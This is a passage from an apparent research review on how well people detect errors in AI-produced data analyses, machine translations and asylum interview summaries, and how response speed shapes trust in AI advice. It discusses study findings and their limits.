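These groups are too small to show whether the layout made the difference. If the layout had no effect, gaps at least this large would still occur about one time in seven. The two sets of readers also saw different text, because the AI had produced new analyses for the second survey.

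The alternatives often had little effect, even when they pointed directly to a shortcoming. Two participants said the alternatives were too technical. Yet on four of the eight tasks, readers who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing the alternatives may have made people think harder in general, but they treat this as early evidence. Only some readers could tell that an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference.

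### How trained analysts check

People who work with data have more ways to check an analysis. Gu and colleagues watched 22 employees of a large software company check answers from the 2023 version of OpenAI's data analysis tool. All had experience with data analysis, though 13 were at most somewhat comfortable with programming. They could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and its intermediate tables. A practice task containing an error had made them wary, and they could work at their own pace. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on wrong answers.

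In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts began by reading the AI's explanation or code to see what it had done. Many turned to the data only after something struck them as wrong.

Starting with the procedure can mislead an analyst, because a wrong procedure may sound sensible. Two participants tested the AI's answer against its own account of how it got there. In a task about returned items, the AI counted units instead of distinct products. One participant looked through the original data with the help of the AI's explanation and code, formed a wrong idea of what the result should be, and accepted the AI's result when it matched. Another was sceptical of a table about flights, but decided that it "looked more or less correct" after comparing it with the AI's explanation and code.

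Gu and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers the analysts caught, but they list the steps in every check, including any moment when the analyst noticed a possible problem. Such a moment appears in 28 of the 39 checks on wrong answers. The other 11 include the two in which an analyst accepted the wrong answer and one that ended without a decision. The 28 checks do not give a detection rate, because an analyst may have noticed something other than the real error, or rejected an answer without a separate moment of noticing a problem.

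### Omissions and visible mistakes

A reader can object to a visible mistake. In one of Gu's tasks, about Bollywood films, the AI's result included *Jurassic World*, and a participant pointed out that it is not a Bollywood film. An omission is harder to notice because the reader has to know what a complete analysis would contain and compare that with what is in front of her.

The marketing professionals flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements. When the AI added new variables to help predict sales, it left out the delayed effect of earlier marketing, among other things. None of the professionals named a variable it should have added. But Virk and Liu did not compare omissions with visible mistakes of equal difficulty, so the size of the difference is unknown.

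Omissions are easier to find when the reader can look at something besides the analysis. In another of Gu's tasks, the AI had to find the five top-rated Nivea products, and it missed those listed under the brand "Nivea Men". At least two of the four analysts who had this task noticed the omission, one by looking through the data tables, where the second brand appeared. Someone with only the AI's explanation would have needed to already know that the brand existed.

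Skitka's flight simulator experiment fits this explanation. Students erred less often when the automated aid failed to report an event than when it gave a wrong instruction, perhaps because their gauges still showed the event. The house buyer has no such gauges, and if the assistant wrongly answers "no debts", it has left out a mortgage recorded on a page she can't read.

### Subject knowledge that goes unused

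Marketing professionals know that sales rise before holidays, but most of those in the study did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering the season. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know, or even ordinary critical thinking, in an unfamiliar technical setting. Many participants commented on the method as a whole instead of examining its steps. One marketing associate, for example, thought that comparing two models seemed productive.

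How an analysis presents its results can also keep people from using their knowledge. The AI reported that its best sales model had a mean squared error of about 134 million. This is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, and few marketing managers could say whether 134 million is good or bad. Its square root, about 11,600, is a typical error in the same units as the sales figures. A manager could compare that with a normal week's sales to judge whether the model was useful. A chief marketing officer complained that the analysis offered no data or illustration, and that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

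Gu's analysts could use more of what they knew because they recognised the operations. One had never used Python, the language of the AI's code, but worked out how to do the same task in SQL, a database language, and compared the steps. The same analyst thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed too many and went back to look at the procedure. Not knowing the programming language was therefore less of an obstacle than it might seem, if the analyst understood what it means to filter, merge or average data.

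Participants also tended to notice errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI said it assumed the "2021" column held each hotel's rank in that year, and two analysts noticed that this was wrong. People can assess an assumption like this without following the code, but only if the assistant states it.

### Checking with the help of AI

A user who can't check an analysis alone might ask a second AI tool to help. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to check an article about the film industry against a dataset of 1,724 films. Participants came from fields such as computer science and engineering, and rated their own experience with charts highly. They could browse the data, draw charts, question a chatbot or request an automatic verdict. The AI tools used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

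The researchers had written the article themselves and included six claims, of which three were true, two were misleading, and one could not be settled from the data. For 79 verdicts on these claims, they could check both the participant's judgement and the automatic verdict against the right answer.

| Type of claim | Verdicts | Automatic check right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
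| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Not possible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

The participants did better than the 57 percent they would have scored by calling every claim true, so they had some ability to tell the claims apart. But they were right only about half the time on the misleading claims. They were also very confident, averaging 6.35 out of 7 across all the verdicts in the study.

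Most of the wrong judgements concerned the claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which was based on the true statistic that dramas have the highest average rating. A chart of ratings by genre confirms the statistic but does not test the claim. Ten of the 22 participants tended to stop once a chart of their own seemed to settle the matter, so they could miss this kind of error.

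Participants and the automatic check had trouble with the same kind of claim. Some people may have followed the AI's verdict, or the claim may have misled them independently. The study can't distinguish these explanations because no group worked without AI. The 29 verdicts on misleading claims also cover only two sentences, and others might have been much easier or harder.

### Whether people check at all

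These participants were all looking for mistakes, which ordinary users may not do. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with CoSLR, an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. Most were students or researchers in software engineering. CoSLR makes users approve its work at several points before it continues.

Survey participants rated, from 1 to 5, how far they trusted AI summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two answered 4 or 5, another 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues interpret the 22 high ratings as willingness to accept unchecked summaries. High ratings came from 30 percent of researchers and 43.5 percent of other participants, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

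The question measured trust rather than reliance. Nobody recorded whether the 22 people would have skipped a check, or whether the summaries were accurate enough to deserve their trust. Islam and colleagues rightly point out that a user can pass a checkpoint by clicking to confirm without reading anything. An organisation that relies on its reviewers has to allow for this. If a third of them approve the work unread and the others catch half of the errors, the review catches only a third of the errors.

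A little experience with AI may not make people more careful with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid relying on the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some users more likely to accept its errors. However, people came to the experiment with different levels of experience, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the subject of an analysis, such as sales forecasts or land registers.

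### What a reader's own check is worth

Suppose a house buyer can read the language of the file but knows nothing about land registers. As before, the answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and a hidden debt would cost €50,000. If she has a 50 percent chance of noticing an error, as readers of the price analysis did in the first survey, her own review saves her €2,500 on average. If readers like her never notice that kind of error, the review saves her nothing, however long it takes.

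This is a problem for anyone who counts the user's own reading as the check that the check-first position requires. A marketing manager's approval of an analysis she can't follow adds little evidence that it is right. Defenders of the position can insist on a more qualified reader, but defenders of track records can reply that such readers are often unavailable. The choice between the two positions depends partly on how many errors a qualified reader catches, which Gu's study did not measure.

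The graded position fits the findings better, provided that users judge their own checks realistically. A lay reader may catch an absurd result or a plainly stated wrong step, but is much less likely to notice a missing variable or document.

### What a decisive study would need

The existing samples are small. If one in four marketing professionals would notice a particular flaw, there is a 6 percent chance that ten of them would all miss it. So when ten people all miss a flaw, it is probably hard to notice, but some of their colleagues might still find it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 50 to 70 percent in how often readers find flaws, a study would need about 90 readers in each group. It would also need many different flaws.

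A better study would use errors that a current assistant made on its own, mixed with sound analyses to measure how often readers flag correct work. Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might detect more errors in their usual work, so the readers would be professionals working with the kind of data they normally use. Researchers could randomly assign them to read the explanation alone, to see the data as well, or to do the analysis without AI. They could also record which files and figures people open, instead of asking whether they would check.

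To compare omissions with visible mistakes fairly, the researchers could give two groups the same analysis, which ignores holidays, and state that flaw in only one group's version. Participants should also make the decision that the analysis was for, such as setting a price, because missing a flaw does no harm if they would have set the same price anyway.

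## Decisions that rest on a language the user cannot read

The house buyer cannot read the documents behind her answer, whereas the marketing professionals who missed flaws in an analysis could at least read the assistant's account of its method. She can judge a translation's fluency (how well it reads) but not its adequacy (how much of the original meaning it keeps), because that would require comparing the translation with the original.

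Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, call a translation misleading when it is fluent but does not adequately convey the meaning of the original. Readers notice poor fluency immediately, but they notice a wrong meaning only if they later learn of the error. Misleading translations made up about 1 percent of the output in a 2016 contest between translation systems (434 of 43,911 segments, which were usually single sentences). The neural systems then coming into use produced more fluent translations than older ones, but when they had too little training data or the text came from an unfamiliar field, they sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original.

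### From one clause to a wrong conclusion

Suppose the bank agrees in its letter to cancel the 2009 mortgage "once the borrower has repaid the loan". Some languages use the same phrase for "once" and "since", as French does with *dès lors que*. The assistant picks the wrong meaning and concludes that the bank is cancelling the mortgage "since the borrower has repaid the loan".

The assistant writes in its summary of the file that the borrower has repaid the 2009 loan and the bank has agreed to cancel the mortgage. The register extract still lists the mortgage, which should be a warning, but the assistant now assumes that nobody has updated the register yet. It tells the buyer that the property carries no debts.

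Every step after the mistranslation is reasonable, and the buyer sees no odd wording. If she asks for evidence, the assistant can quote the bank's letter in good English that repeats the error. An assistant that reads the original may never write out a translation, so a bilingual friend would have to find the decisive sentence in the file himself.

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users’ Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, produced the same effect with real translation errors. They gave a language model short English passages and multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. Then they replaced each passage with a machine translation of the same text from spoken French. In 11 of the 16 cases, a translation error led the model to a wrong answer. They chose the cases deliberately, so this is not an error rate. Both the translation program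 and the language model were several years old.

A low error rate per sentence can still matter when a few sentences decide the answer. If three clauses determine whether the house has debts, and each has a 1 percent chance of misleading the assistant, the chance that at least one does is about 3 percent. That risk justifies the €50 backtranslation and almost justifies the €1,500 lawyer, even before counting skipped pages or legal mistakes. But the 1 percent figure comes from ten-year-old systems translating news. Current systems may do much better, though old deeds may be harder to translate than news.

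### Readers' reactions to clumsy and misleading translations

Martindale and Carpuat tested how translation errors affect trust, using 89 valid responses from American adults who read five machine translations of news passages. The first three and the last were good translations and were the same for everyone. The fourth was another good translation for 29 people, a clumsy one for 32 and a misleading one for 28. After rating their trust in each translation and in the system, participants read a human translation and could revise their ratings.

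The clumsy translation reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered with the next good translation. The misleading one reduced it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change among people who saw only good translations. Average trust in the misleading translation did not clearly change after people read the human version (3.00 before, 3.11 after).

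People had good reason to distrust the clumsy passage, since half of those who had understood all the good translations misunderstood it. The weak reaction to the misleading passage is harder to interpret, because nobody checked whether participants had understood the human translation. Some may never have realised that the machine translation was misleading. Each kind of error also appeared in only one passage, so the result may partly reflect those particular texts.

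### The museum experiment

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item by retracing her steps through the museum. In each of four rounds, they saw a short Spanish message from her with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and said how confident they were. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

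The translations in the first and last rounds were correct. The two middle rounds contained errors, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of error.

| Kind of error | What the Spanish meant | English translation | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency error | I looked at the children's books in the library room | "I looked at the children's bros in the library room" | None, since the right picture still fits best |
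| Harmless adequacy error | I went up to the third floor | "Take it to the third floor" | None, since the right picture still fits best |
| Harmful adequacy error | I saw a story come to life | "I saw history come to life" | Points to a screen showing a historical speech instead of an illuminated book |

In both adequacy groups, the Spanish for "several small screens" was mistranslated as "several girls in glasses". In the harmless version, the correct picture happened to show screens with women in glasses, so people who believed the translation still chose correctly. In the harmful version, the girl in glasses was in the wrong picture. The harm therefore depended on the decision as well as the translation, and a user who judged the system by her results could have counted the harmless mistranslation as a success.

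By their own account, 63 participants knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well. The results differed sharply between these groups.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Rated fluency errors lower? | Rated adequacy errors lower? | Choices after harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Less accurate |
| Some | Yes | No | Less accurate |
| High | Yes | Yes | No detectable difference |

In the researchers' statistical model, a harmful error cut the odds of choosing the right picture by a factor of about nine. Someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would then be right about half the time. This is only a rough guide, because the effect depended on how well people knew Spanish.

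Surprisingly, people who knew no Spanish did not mark down phrases like "children's bros", which English speakers had found faulty in the researchers' preliminary checks. But only about 21 of them saw each kind of error, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The finding about people who knew some Spanish is better supported and may be more worrying, because they noticed the harmless clumsy wording but missed the errors that led them to choose the wrong picture.

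The kind of translation error had no significant effect on readers' confidence, so feeling sure of a choice gave them little reason to think the translation was right.

Participants also reported whether they had judged the translations by intuition, by comparing the Spanish with the English, or by using their knowledge of Spanish. Those who saw harmful errors were more likely to report comparing the texts, but doing so did not keep people without good Spanish from making bad choices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations because they could not assess them and did not know what else to do, rather than because they believed them.

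The task itself may explain some of this, because participants had to choose a picture and had no dictionary, interpreter or option to decline. Someone who knew no Spanish probably couldn't do better than follow the translation, even though it sometimes led to the wrong picture. The house buyer has other options, such as waiting or hiring a lawyer, so her reliance would be harder to excuse.

People who encountered errors rated their willingness to use the translator again from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after harmful ones and 2.81 after fluency errors. Both lower scores differed significantly from 3.00, but not from each other. The drops are small, and harmless fluency errors such as "bros" reduced willingness at least as much as errors that led people to the wrong picture.

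Participants could react to harmful errors only because the researchers told them after each round whether they had chosen correctly, and the buyer gets no such feedback. Xiao and colleagues also warn that the stakes were low and that museum visitors who volunteer for a study may read more carefully than most users.

### Whether practice helps

Han and colleagues tested whether people learn with practice which translations to distrust. Their 45 participants heard French passages one sentence at a time and saw a machine translation of each, which they could accept or ask to have replaced by a professional translation. A question-answering program then used the resulting English passage to answer a multiple-choice question. Because the program chose the answer, participants could not use general knowledge to make up for a bad translation.

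A right answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each retranslation. In a four-sentence passage, a right answer earned 9 points after one retranslation, 6 after two and none after four. A wrong answer lost 6 points. Retranslating one sentence therefore reduces the score by 3 points, while missing an error reduces it by 18, the difference between gaining 12 and losing 6. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, a participant should request a retranslation whenever she thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the sentence will cause a wrong answer.

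Each participant worked through the 16 selected cases. Han and colleagues grouped participants by knowledge of French and measured how their results changed with each additional question.

| French | Participants | Answers right | Average final score | Change in points per question | Change in accuracy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | 64.4% | 38.5 | −0.002 | +0.9 percentage points |
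| Intermediate | 18 | 68.1% | 40.5 | +0.196 | +1.8 percentage points |
| Fluent | 14 | 69.6% | 57.0 | +0.163 | +1.6 percentage points |

Intermediate speakers' scores trended upward, and by the last question they were earning about three points more per question. Basic speakers' scores did not improve. Their accuracy rose somewhat, but they also requested more retranslations, apparently to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer, and this offset the gain. They had become more cautious without getting much better at telling which sentences were wrong.

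If every passage had four sentences and each error was in one of them, someone who retranslated two random sentences every time would get 66 percent of the answers right and finish with about 30 points. Someone who always found the error would finish with 159. Basic speakers got 64 percent right and scored 38.5, so they chose sentences only slightly better than chance. Even fluent speakers scored far below the maximum.

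Participants learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural wording and from words that sounded alike in the recording. In their own notes, they mentioned overly literal translation most often. These are mainly signs of poor fluency. They found it hardest to learn from errors linked to the topic, although the system did worse on sport than on science. Basic speakers learned more slowly even from unnatural wording, where the gap between their score and the best possible one shrank by 0.14 points per question, about half as fast as for the other groups.

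This is probably because someone who understands the French learns more from a lost point. She can compare the recording with the English and work out which sentence was wrong, and why. A basic speaker often learns only that something went wrong.

The groups are small, and the way Han and colleagues formed them may exaggerate the differences. They started from people's own ratings of their French, then moved some people up or down based on how well they judged translations in separate exercises. People who judged translations badly were therefore more likely to end up in the basic group. Basic and intermediate speakers also had nearly the same total scores, so the evidence that intermediate speakers did better comes mainly from their improvement.

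Participants who saw the system's written transcription of the French averaged 49.8 points, compared with 46.9 for those without extra help. Those who saw suspected errors highlighted in the English got the most answers right (70 percent) but averaged only 38.5 points, because they often had every highlighted sentence retranslated. The highlighting program had access to the correct English text, which an ordinary user would not have.

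These results weaken one version of the track-record position. Someone who cannot read the source language may feel, after years of using a translation tool without apparent trouble, that she knows when to trust it, but she has learned more about the fluency of its translations than about their accuracy.

### Detecting and repairing errors in conversation

Unlike a document, a conversation gives people a chance to notice misunderstandings, because the other person can object. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied 19 chats held through Google Translate in 2021. In each chat, one person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. They acted out a disagreement between a tenant and a landlord, a cleaner and a client, or a nanny and a parent. Afterwards, the researchers showed them the original messages beside the translations.

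Participants judged the translations by their fluency and whether the conversation seemed to flow. In one chat, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether he had experience with allergies and training with an adrenaline injector. The nanny, reading the Igbo translation, took this to mean that the child was stubborn and replied that he could handle the children. His answer made sense as a reply to the original question, so the parent moved on. The nanny said at the start of his interview that he had understood everything.

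Robertson and Díaz found few misunderstandings that had gone completely unnoticed like this one. More often, people realised that something was wrong and carried on anyway. The researchers counted what they did:

| Response to a confusing message | Times |
|---|---|
| Ignored the confusing part | 60 |
| Guessed the meaning | 21 |
| Asked for clarification | 20 |
| Replied in general terms | 3 |
| Repeated a message | 3 |
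| Simplified a message | 2 |

These counts are rough because they depend partly on what people mentioned in interviews. Still, people asked for clarification in fewer than one in five of these cases. Ignoring a confusing sentence often kept the conversation going, but a vague reply could also convince the other person that the message had been understood.

People also struggled to tell a translation error from a rude or careless partner. One tenant politely asked when someone could fix the ceiling. The landlord read "Please hurry up" and thought the tenant was impatient. An English speaker simplified a request to try to help the translator, and ended up giving blunt orders that he would not normally give.

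The house buyer can question her assistant too, but it did not write the deeds, and if it misread them, its answers may repeat the mistake.

### Medicine and policing

According to the literature reviewed in *Opportunities for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Liebling, Robertson and colleagues, 2022), people widely use machine translation in healthcare, law, immigration and policing. The extent of this use is hard to know, partly because policymakers may discourage it. Many examples from policing came to light only through journalists or court cases.

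In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because of a wrong translation on Facebook. Martindale and Carpuat cite a report in the newspaper *Haaretz*, whose headline said that Facebook had translated "good morning" as "attack them". Anyone who could read the original post could have caught the error in seconds. The police relied on the translation, and the error harmed the man they arrested.

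There is more research on machine translation in medicine. Some studies found promising results for Spanish and Chinese, while others found it unreliable for languages with less training data. In simulated emergencies, Spanish- and Chinese-speaking patients who communicated through Google Translate or an app with fixed phrases found it difficult and unpleasant to explain their needs. Researchers have advised doctors to use simple language and watch patients' faces for confusion, but Liebling and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested whether this works.

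*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) reports interviews with 20 clinicians about how they communicate with patients across language barriers, including whether and how they use machine translation. It argues that researchers need to study this use in practice before they can help people trust the tools appropriately. Interviews are a good way to learn when clinicians use a translation app, but a poor way to learn how often it misleads them, because clinicians cannot report mistranslations they never noticed.

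### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims and has an AI tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024, in which 60 and then 45 decision-makers used the tool. They reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent.

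Specialists checked every summary before decision-makers saw it, and removed from the pilot the 9 percent they found to be inaccurate or missing information. Of the users who saw the remaining summaries, 23 percent were not fully confident in them. This seems to be about six people, because only 26 answered the survey. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left references to the transcript out of the summaries, so a decision-maker who doubted a statement had to search for its source.

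The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. But it had already removed the summaries that its specialists considered faulty, so the pilot provides little evidence about what happens when a decision-maker receives a bad summary, which is the main risk in ordinary use.

The evaluation does not mention interpreters or translation, so the 9 percent is not a translation error rate. The campaign group Open Rights Group argues in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds a risk of misinterpretation. If an interpreter turns "they threatened my brother" into "my brother threatened them", an accurate summary of the transcript will repeat the error, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

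Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the tool went to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026 and that the Home Office does not tell claimants about it. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post that draws on freedom of information replies, reports that of 203 summaries checked since April, 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed.

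This failure rate is much higher than the pilot's 9 percent, but the two are not directly comparable. A live summary fails if checkers find it factually inconsistent or not useful for getting to know the case, so some failures may not be errors. But leaving out the most important facts lowers a live summary's score without making it fail, whereas the pilot's 9 percent included summaries with missing information. Both critics put the share of summaries checked at about 0.3 percent. Illingworth estimated it from the average caseload because the Home Office had not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

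The government replies that the summary is only an aid. In a written answer in April 2026, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) page, the minister Alex Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence on a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. That is too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the full transcript faster. The Home Office could measure whether decision-makers read every page, which matters more than the time saved.

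Claimants are best placed to notice that a summary has changed their story. Illingworth notes that they may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. Showing it to them in a language they can read would provide an independent check, though the translation would have to be accurate.

### When the alternative is no interpreter

Defenders of machine translation can reply that a good interpreter is often not a realistic alternative. Liebling and colleagues found that interpreters are hard to arrange in emergencies, at small clinics and for less common languages. Healthcare researchers agree that professional interpreters are always preferable, but seem to accept machine translation as a "valuable last resort".

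Suppose a clinic makes a serious mistake with 20 percent of patients whose language the staff don't speak if it has no translation, 8 percent with machine translation, and 2 percent with an interpreter. At three in the morning, when no interpreter is available, staff should use machine translation. A strict rule against acting on unchecked translations would be wrong here because it would harm more patients than it protected. But if the clinic then stops hiring interpreters for daytime appointments because it considers machine translation good enough, serious mistakes at those appointments rise from 2 to 8 percent.

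The reply also assumes that an imperfect translation is better than none, which is not always true. In the cashew example, the translation led the parent to believe that the nanny had answered her question. Without it, she would have known that he had not. A bad translation is most dangerous when it leads someone to go ahead with something she would otherwise have postponed.

The reply is weak for the house buyer, who can wait a few days and pay a lawyer who reads the language. It is also a weak justification for acting on a summary of an asylum interview, because the decision-maker already has the full transcript in English. It is strongest when delay is dangerous and no qualified person is available. Even then, a doctor can choose treatment that would be safe if the translation were wrong, and call an interpreter in the morning.

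## How speed and repeated use affect reliance

Speed and repeated use could affect reliance in three separate ways. People may check less when they are in a hurry. A doctor who uses machine translation at three in the morning may have no time to check it, even if a colleague down the corridor speaks the language. The assistant's own speed could also change how much people trust its answer. The house buyer got an answer about 400 pages in two minutes, and she might take that as a sign of competence or of carelessness. Finally, people who use an assistant every week may come to rely on it more over time and gradually stop checking it.

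### Fast and slow forecasts

People tend to think better of a forecast if a colleague took a long time over it. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people think slightly worse of an algorithm's forecast if it was slow. They ran seven online studies with 1,928 participants. In the first three, participants imagined working in university admissions or in sales and having to forecast a student's success or a product's sales. A colleague or a statistical algorithm supplied each forecast, either quickly ("immediately", for example) or slowly ("after a long pause"), and participants rated how accurate they thought it was.

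In the third study, the colleague's slow forecasts averaged 4.85 on a seven-point scale and the fast ones 3.34. The algorithm's slow forecasts averaged 4.69 and its fast ones 4.91. Speed raised the algorithm's average about a seventh as much as it lowered the colleague's.

Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference to people's beliefs about effort. Participants took a slow response as a sign of more effort, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. But 81 percent thought forecasting sales was difficult for a human, while 79 percent thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants rated a colleague's forecast as more accurate when they believed the colleague had worked harder, but for the algorithm, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy.

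This explains why slowness doesn't raise people's ratings of an algorithm, but not why it lowers them, because effort that people disregard can't lower their ratings. Efendić and colleagues accept that there must be another cause and suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a software fault.

In two smaller studies, with 100 participants each, the researchers varied how difficult the forecast was. An easy forecast drew on nine or ten pieces of information, and a very difficult one on only one or two. When the task was difficult, participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than fast ones. If that applies to algorithms, and the house buyer thinks reading 400 pages is hard for a machine, she might find a two-minute answer less reassuring than one that took an hour. But the result combines forecasts by colleagues and by algorithms, and about 50 people in each group are too few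 to say much about algorithms alone.

Another study suggests that slow forecasts reduce people's willingness to rely on an algorithm more than fast ones increase it. Participants rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 out of 7 for slow forecasts and 3.48 for fast ones. Fifty other people, who knew nothing about the algorithm's speed, averaged 3.54, almost the same as for fast forecasts.

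Only the last study asked people to act on the forecasts. Two hundred participants saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 English football matches, picked three, and earned five pence for each one that came true. The screen showed that the fast predictions had taken about 1 to 3 seconds and the slow ones 11 to 13. The researchers assigned these times at random, so they were unrelated to accuracy. Even so, 63.5 percent of the picks were fast predictions. The share was 59.3 percent among British participants and 67.6 percent among Americans, who knew less about the league. People may rely on speed more when they know less about the subject, although Britons and Americans could differ for other reasons. Everyone had to pick three predictions, so the study shows which ones people preferred, not how readily they would have accepted a wrong one.

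### Chatbots that pause before answering

A more recent experiment seems to contradict these results. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to complete three writing or advice tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The tasks included writing a slogan and helping someone choose between a promotion and a new job. The chatbot paused for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word, then wrote at the same speed for everyone.

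People who waited 2 seconds for answers rated their thoughtfulness 5.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09 for people who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 and 6.44). According to the paper's summary, the 20-second group also found the answers more useful than the 2-second group did, but the paper's analysis showed no significant difference between those two groups.

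Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it to mean the AI was thinking or processing. That fits the effort explanation if people believe good advice takes effort even for a machine, but Tan and colleagues did not ask how difficult people thought the tasks were. About 14 percent suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because thoughtfulness is different from accuracy. The item closest to Efendić's accuracy question was whether participants trusted the information the assistant gave them, and Tan and colleagues found no significant effect of the delay on that trust. Although the delay changed what participants thought of the answers, it had no visible effect on how often they sent new requests or copied the chatbot's text.

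### The same words at different speeds

The effect of speed is hard to isolate outside the laboratory because slow answers are often longer or come from stronger models. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) avoids this problem using data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one.

In March 2026, the website began reusing some answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to show the stored answer or have the model write a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, taking a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored ones appeared in full in a median of 0.3 seconds. Among visitors who preferred one of the two answers they saw, showing a stored answer instead of a new one lowered its chance of being preferred by about 26 percentage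 points.

Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. On average, the same text won 57 percent of its votes in the gradual version and 29 percent in the instant version. Visitors were 23 percentage points less likely to call the instant version complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

The extra time did not explain this preference. When both answers appeared gradually, one that took unusually long for its length did no better in the vote. Visitors may have seen the writing as evidence of work or found it easier to read text that arrived a little at a time, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

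The size of the effect may not carry over to an ordinary assistant. An instant answer on compar:IA usually appeared beside another that was still being written, which made the contrast obvious. When both answers appeared instantly, visitors still gave them fewer thumbs-up than usual, but the drop was about half as large. Ten questions also accounted for 62 percent of the answers that the site could have reused, and many were as simple as asking for the capital of France. Most importantly, visitors were choosing the better of two answers, which is different from deciding whether to act on one.

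### Fast advice that is wrong

To find out whether speed leads to overreliance, researchers have to measure what people do when the advice is wrong. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 17 people who watched a simulated drone flight through a virtual-reality headset. Whenever an object came into view, a marker turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it did not. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong and had 2.5 seconds to make their own decision.

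One version of the AI responded instantly and was right 78 percent of the time, while the other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, participants were right in 50.2 percent of cases with the fast version and 61.1 percent with the slow one. When the AI was right, they were right in 87.1 percent of cases with the fast version and 90.3 percent with the slow one.

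The slow version was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of speed. The difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the result, since people would normally trust a more accurate assistant more and find its mistakes harder to resist. A simpler explanation is that the delay gave participants about a second to look at the object themselves, and some may have pressed the button before any advice appeared. The figure for the slow version also comes from only about 15 wrong signals per person, and the paper is inconsistent about whether viewing conditions changed between rounds.

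Baker and colleagues then combined the recorded answers to simulate teams of eight. These teams were 74 percent accurate when the fast version was wrong and 100 percent accurate when the slow version was wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to fast advice pushing everyone into the same mistakes. That may be so, but pooling answers from people who are right only half the time would probably not help much even without shared mistakes.

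| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result | Measured acceptance of wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | Stated speed of a forecast | Ratings, and choices for a bonus | People slightly preferred fast algorithmic forecasts | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Pause before a chatbot's first word | Ratings and use of the chatbot | People found answers after 2 seconds less thoughtful, but trusted them as much | No |
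| Chen and colleagues | Same text shown at once or gradually | Votes between two answers | Text shown at once lost more votes | No |
| Baker and colleagues | Speed and accuracy of advice together | Decisions after right and wrong advice | People resisted wrong advice less often when it was fast | Yes |

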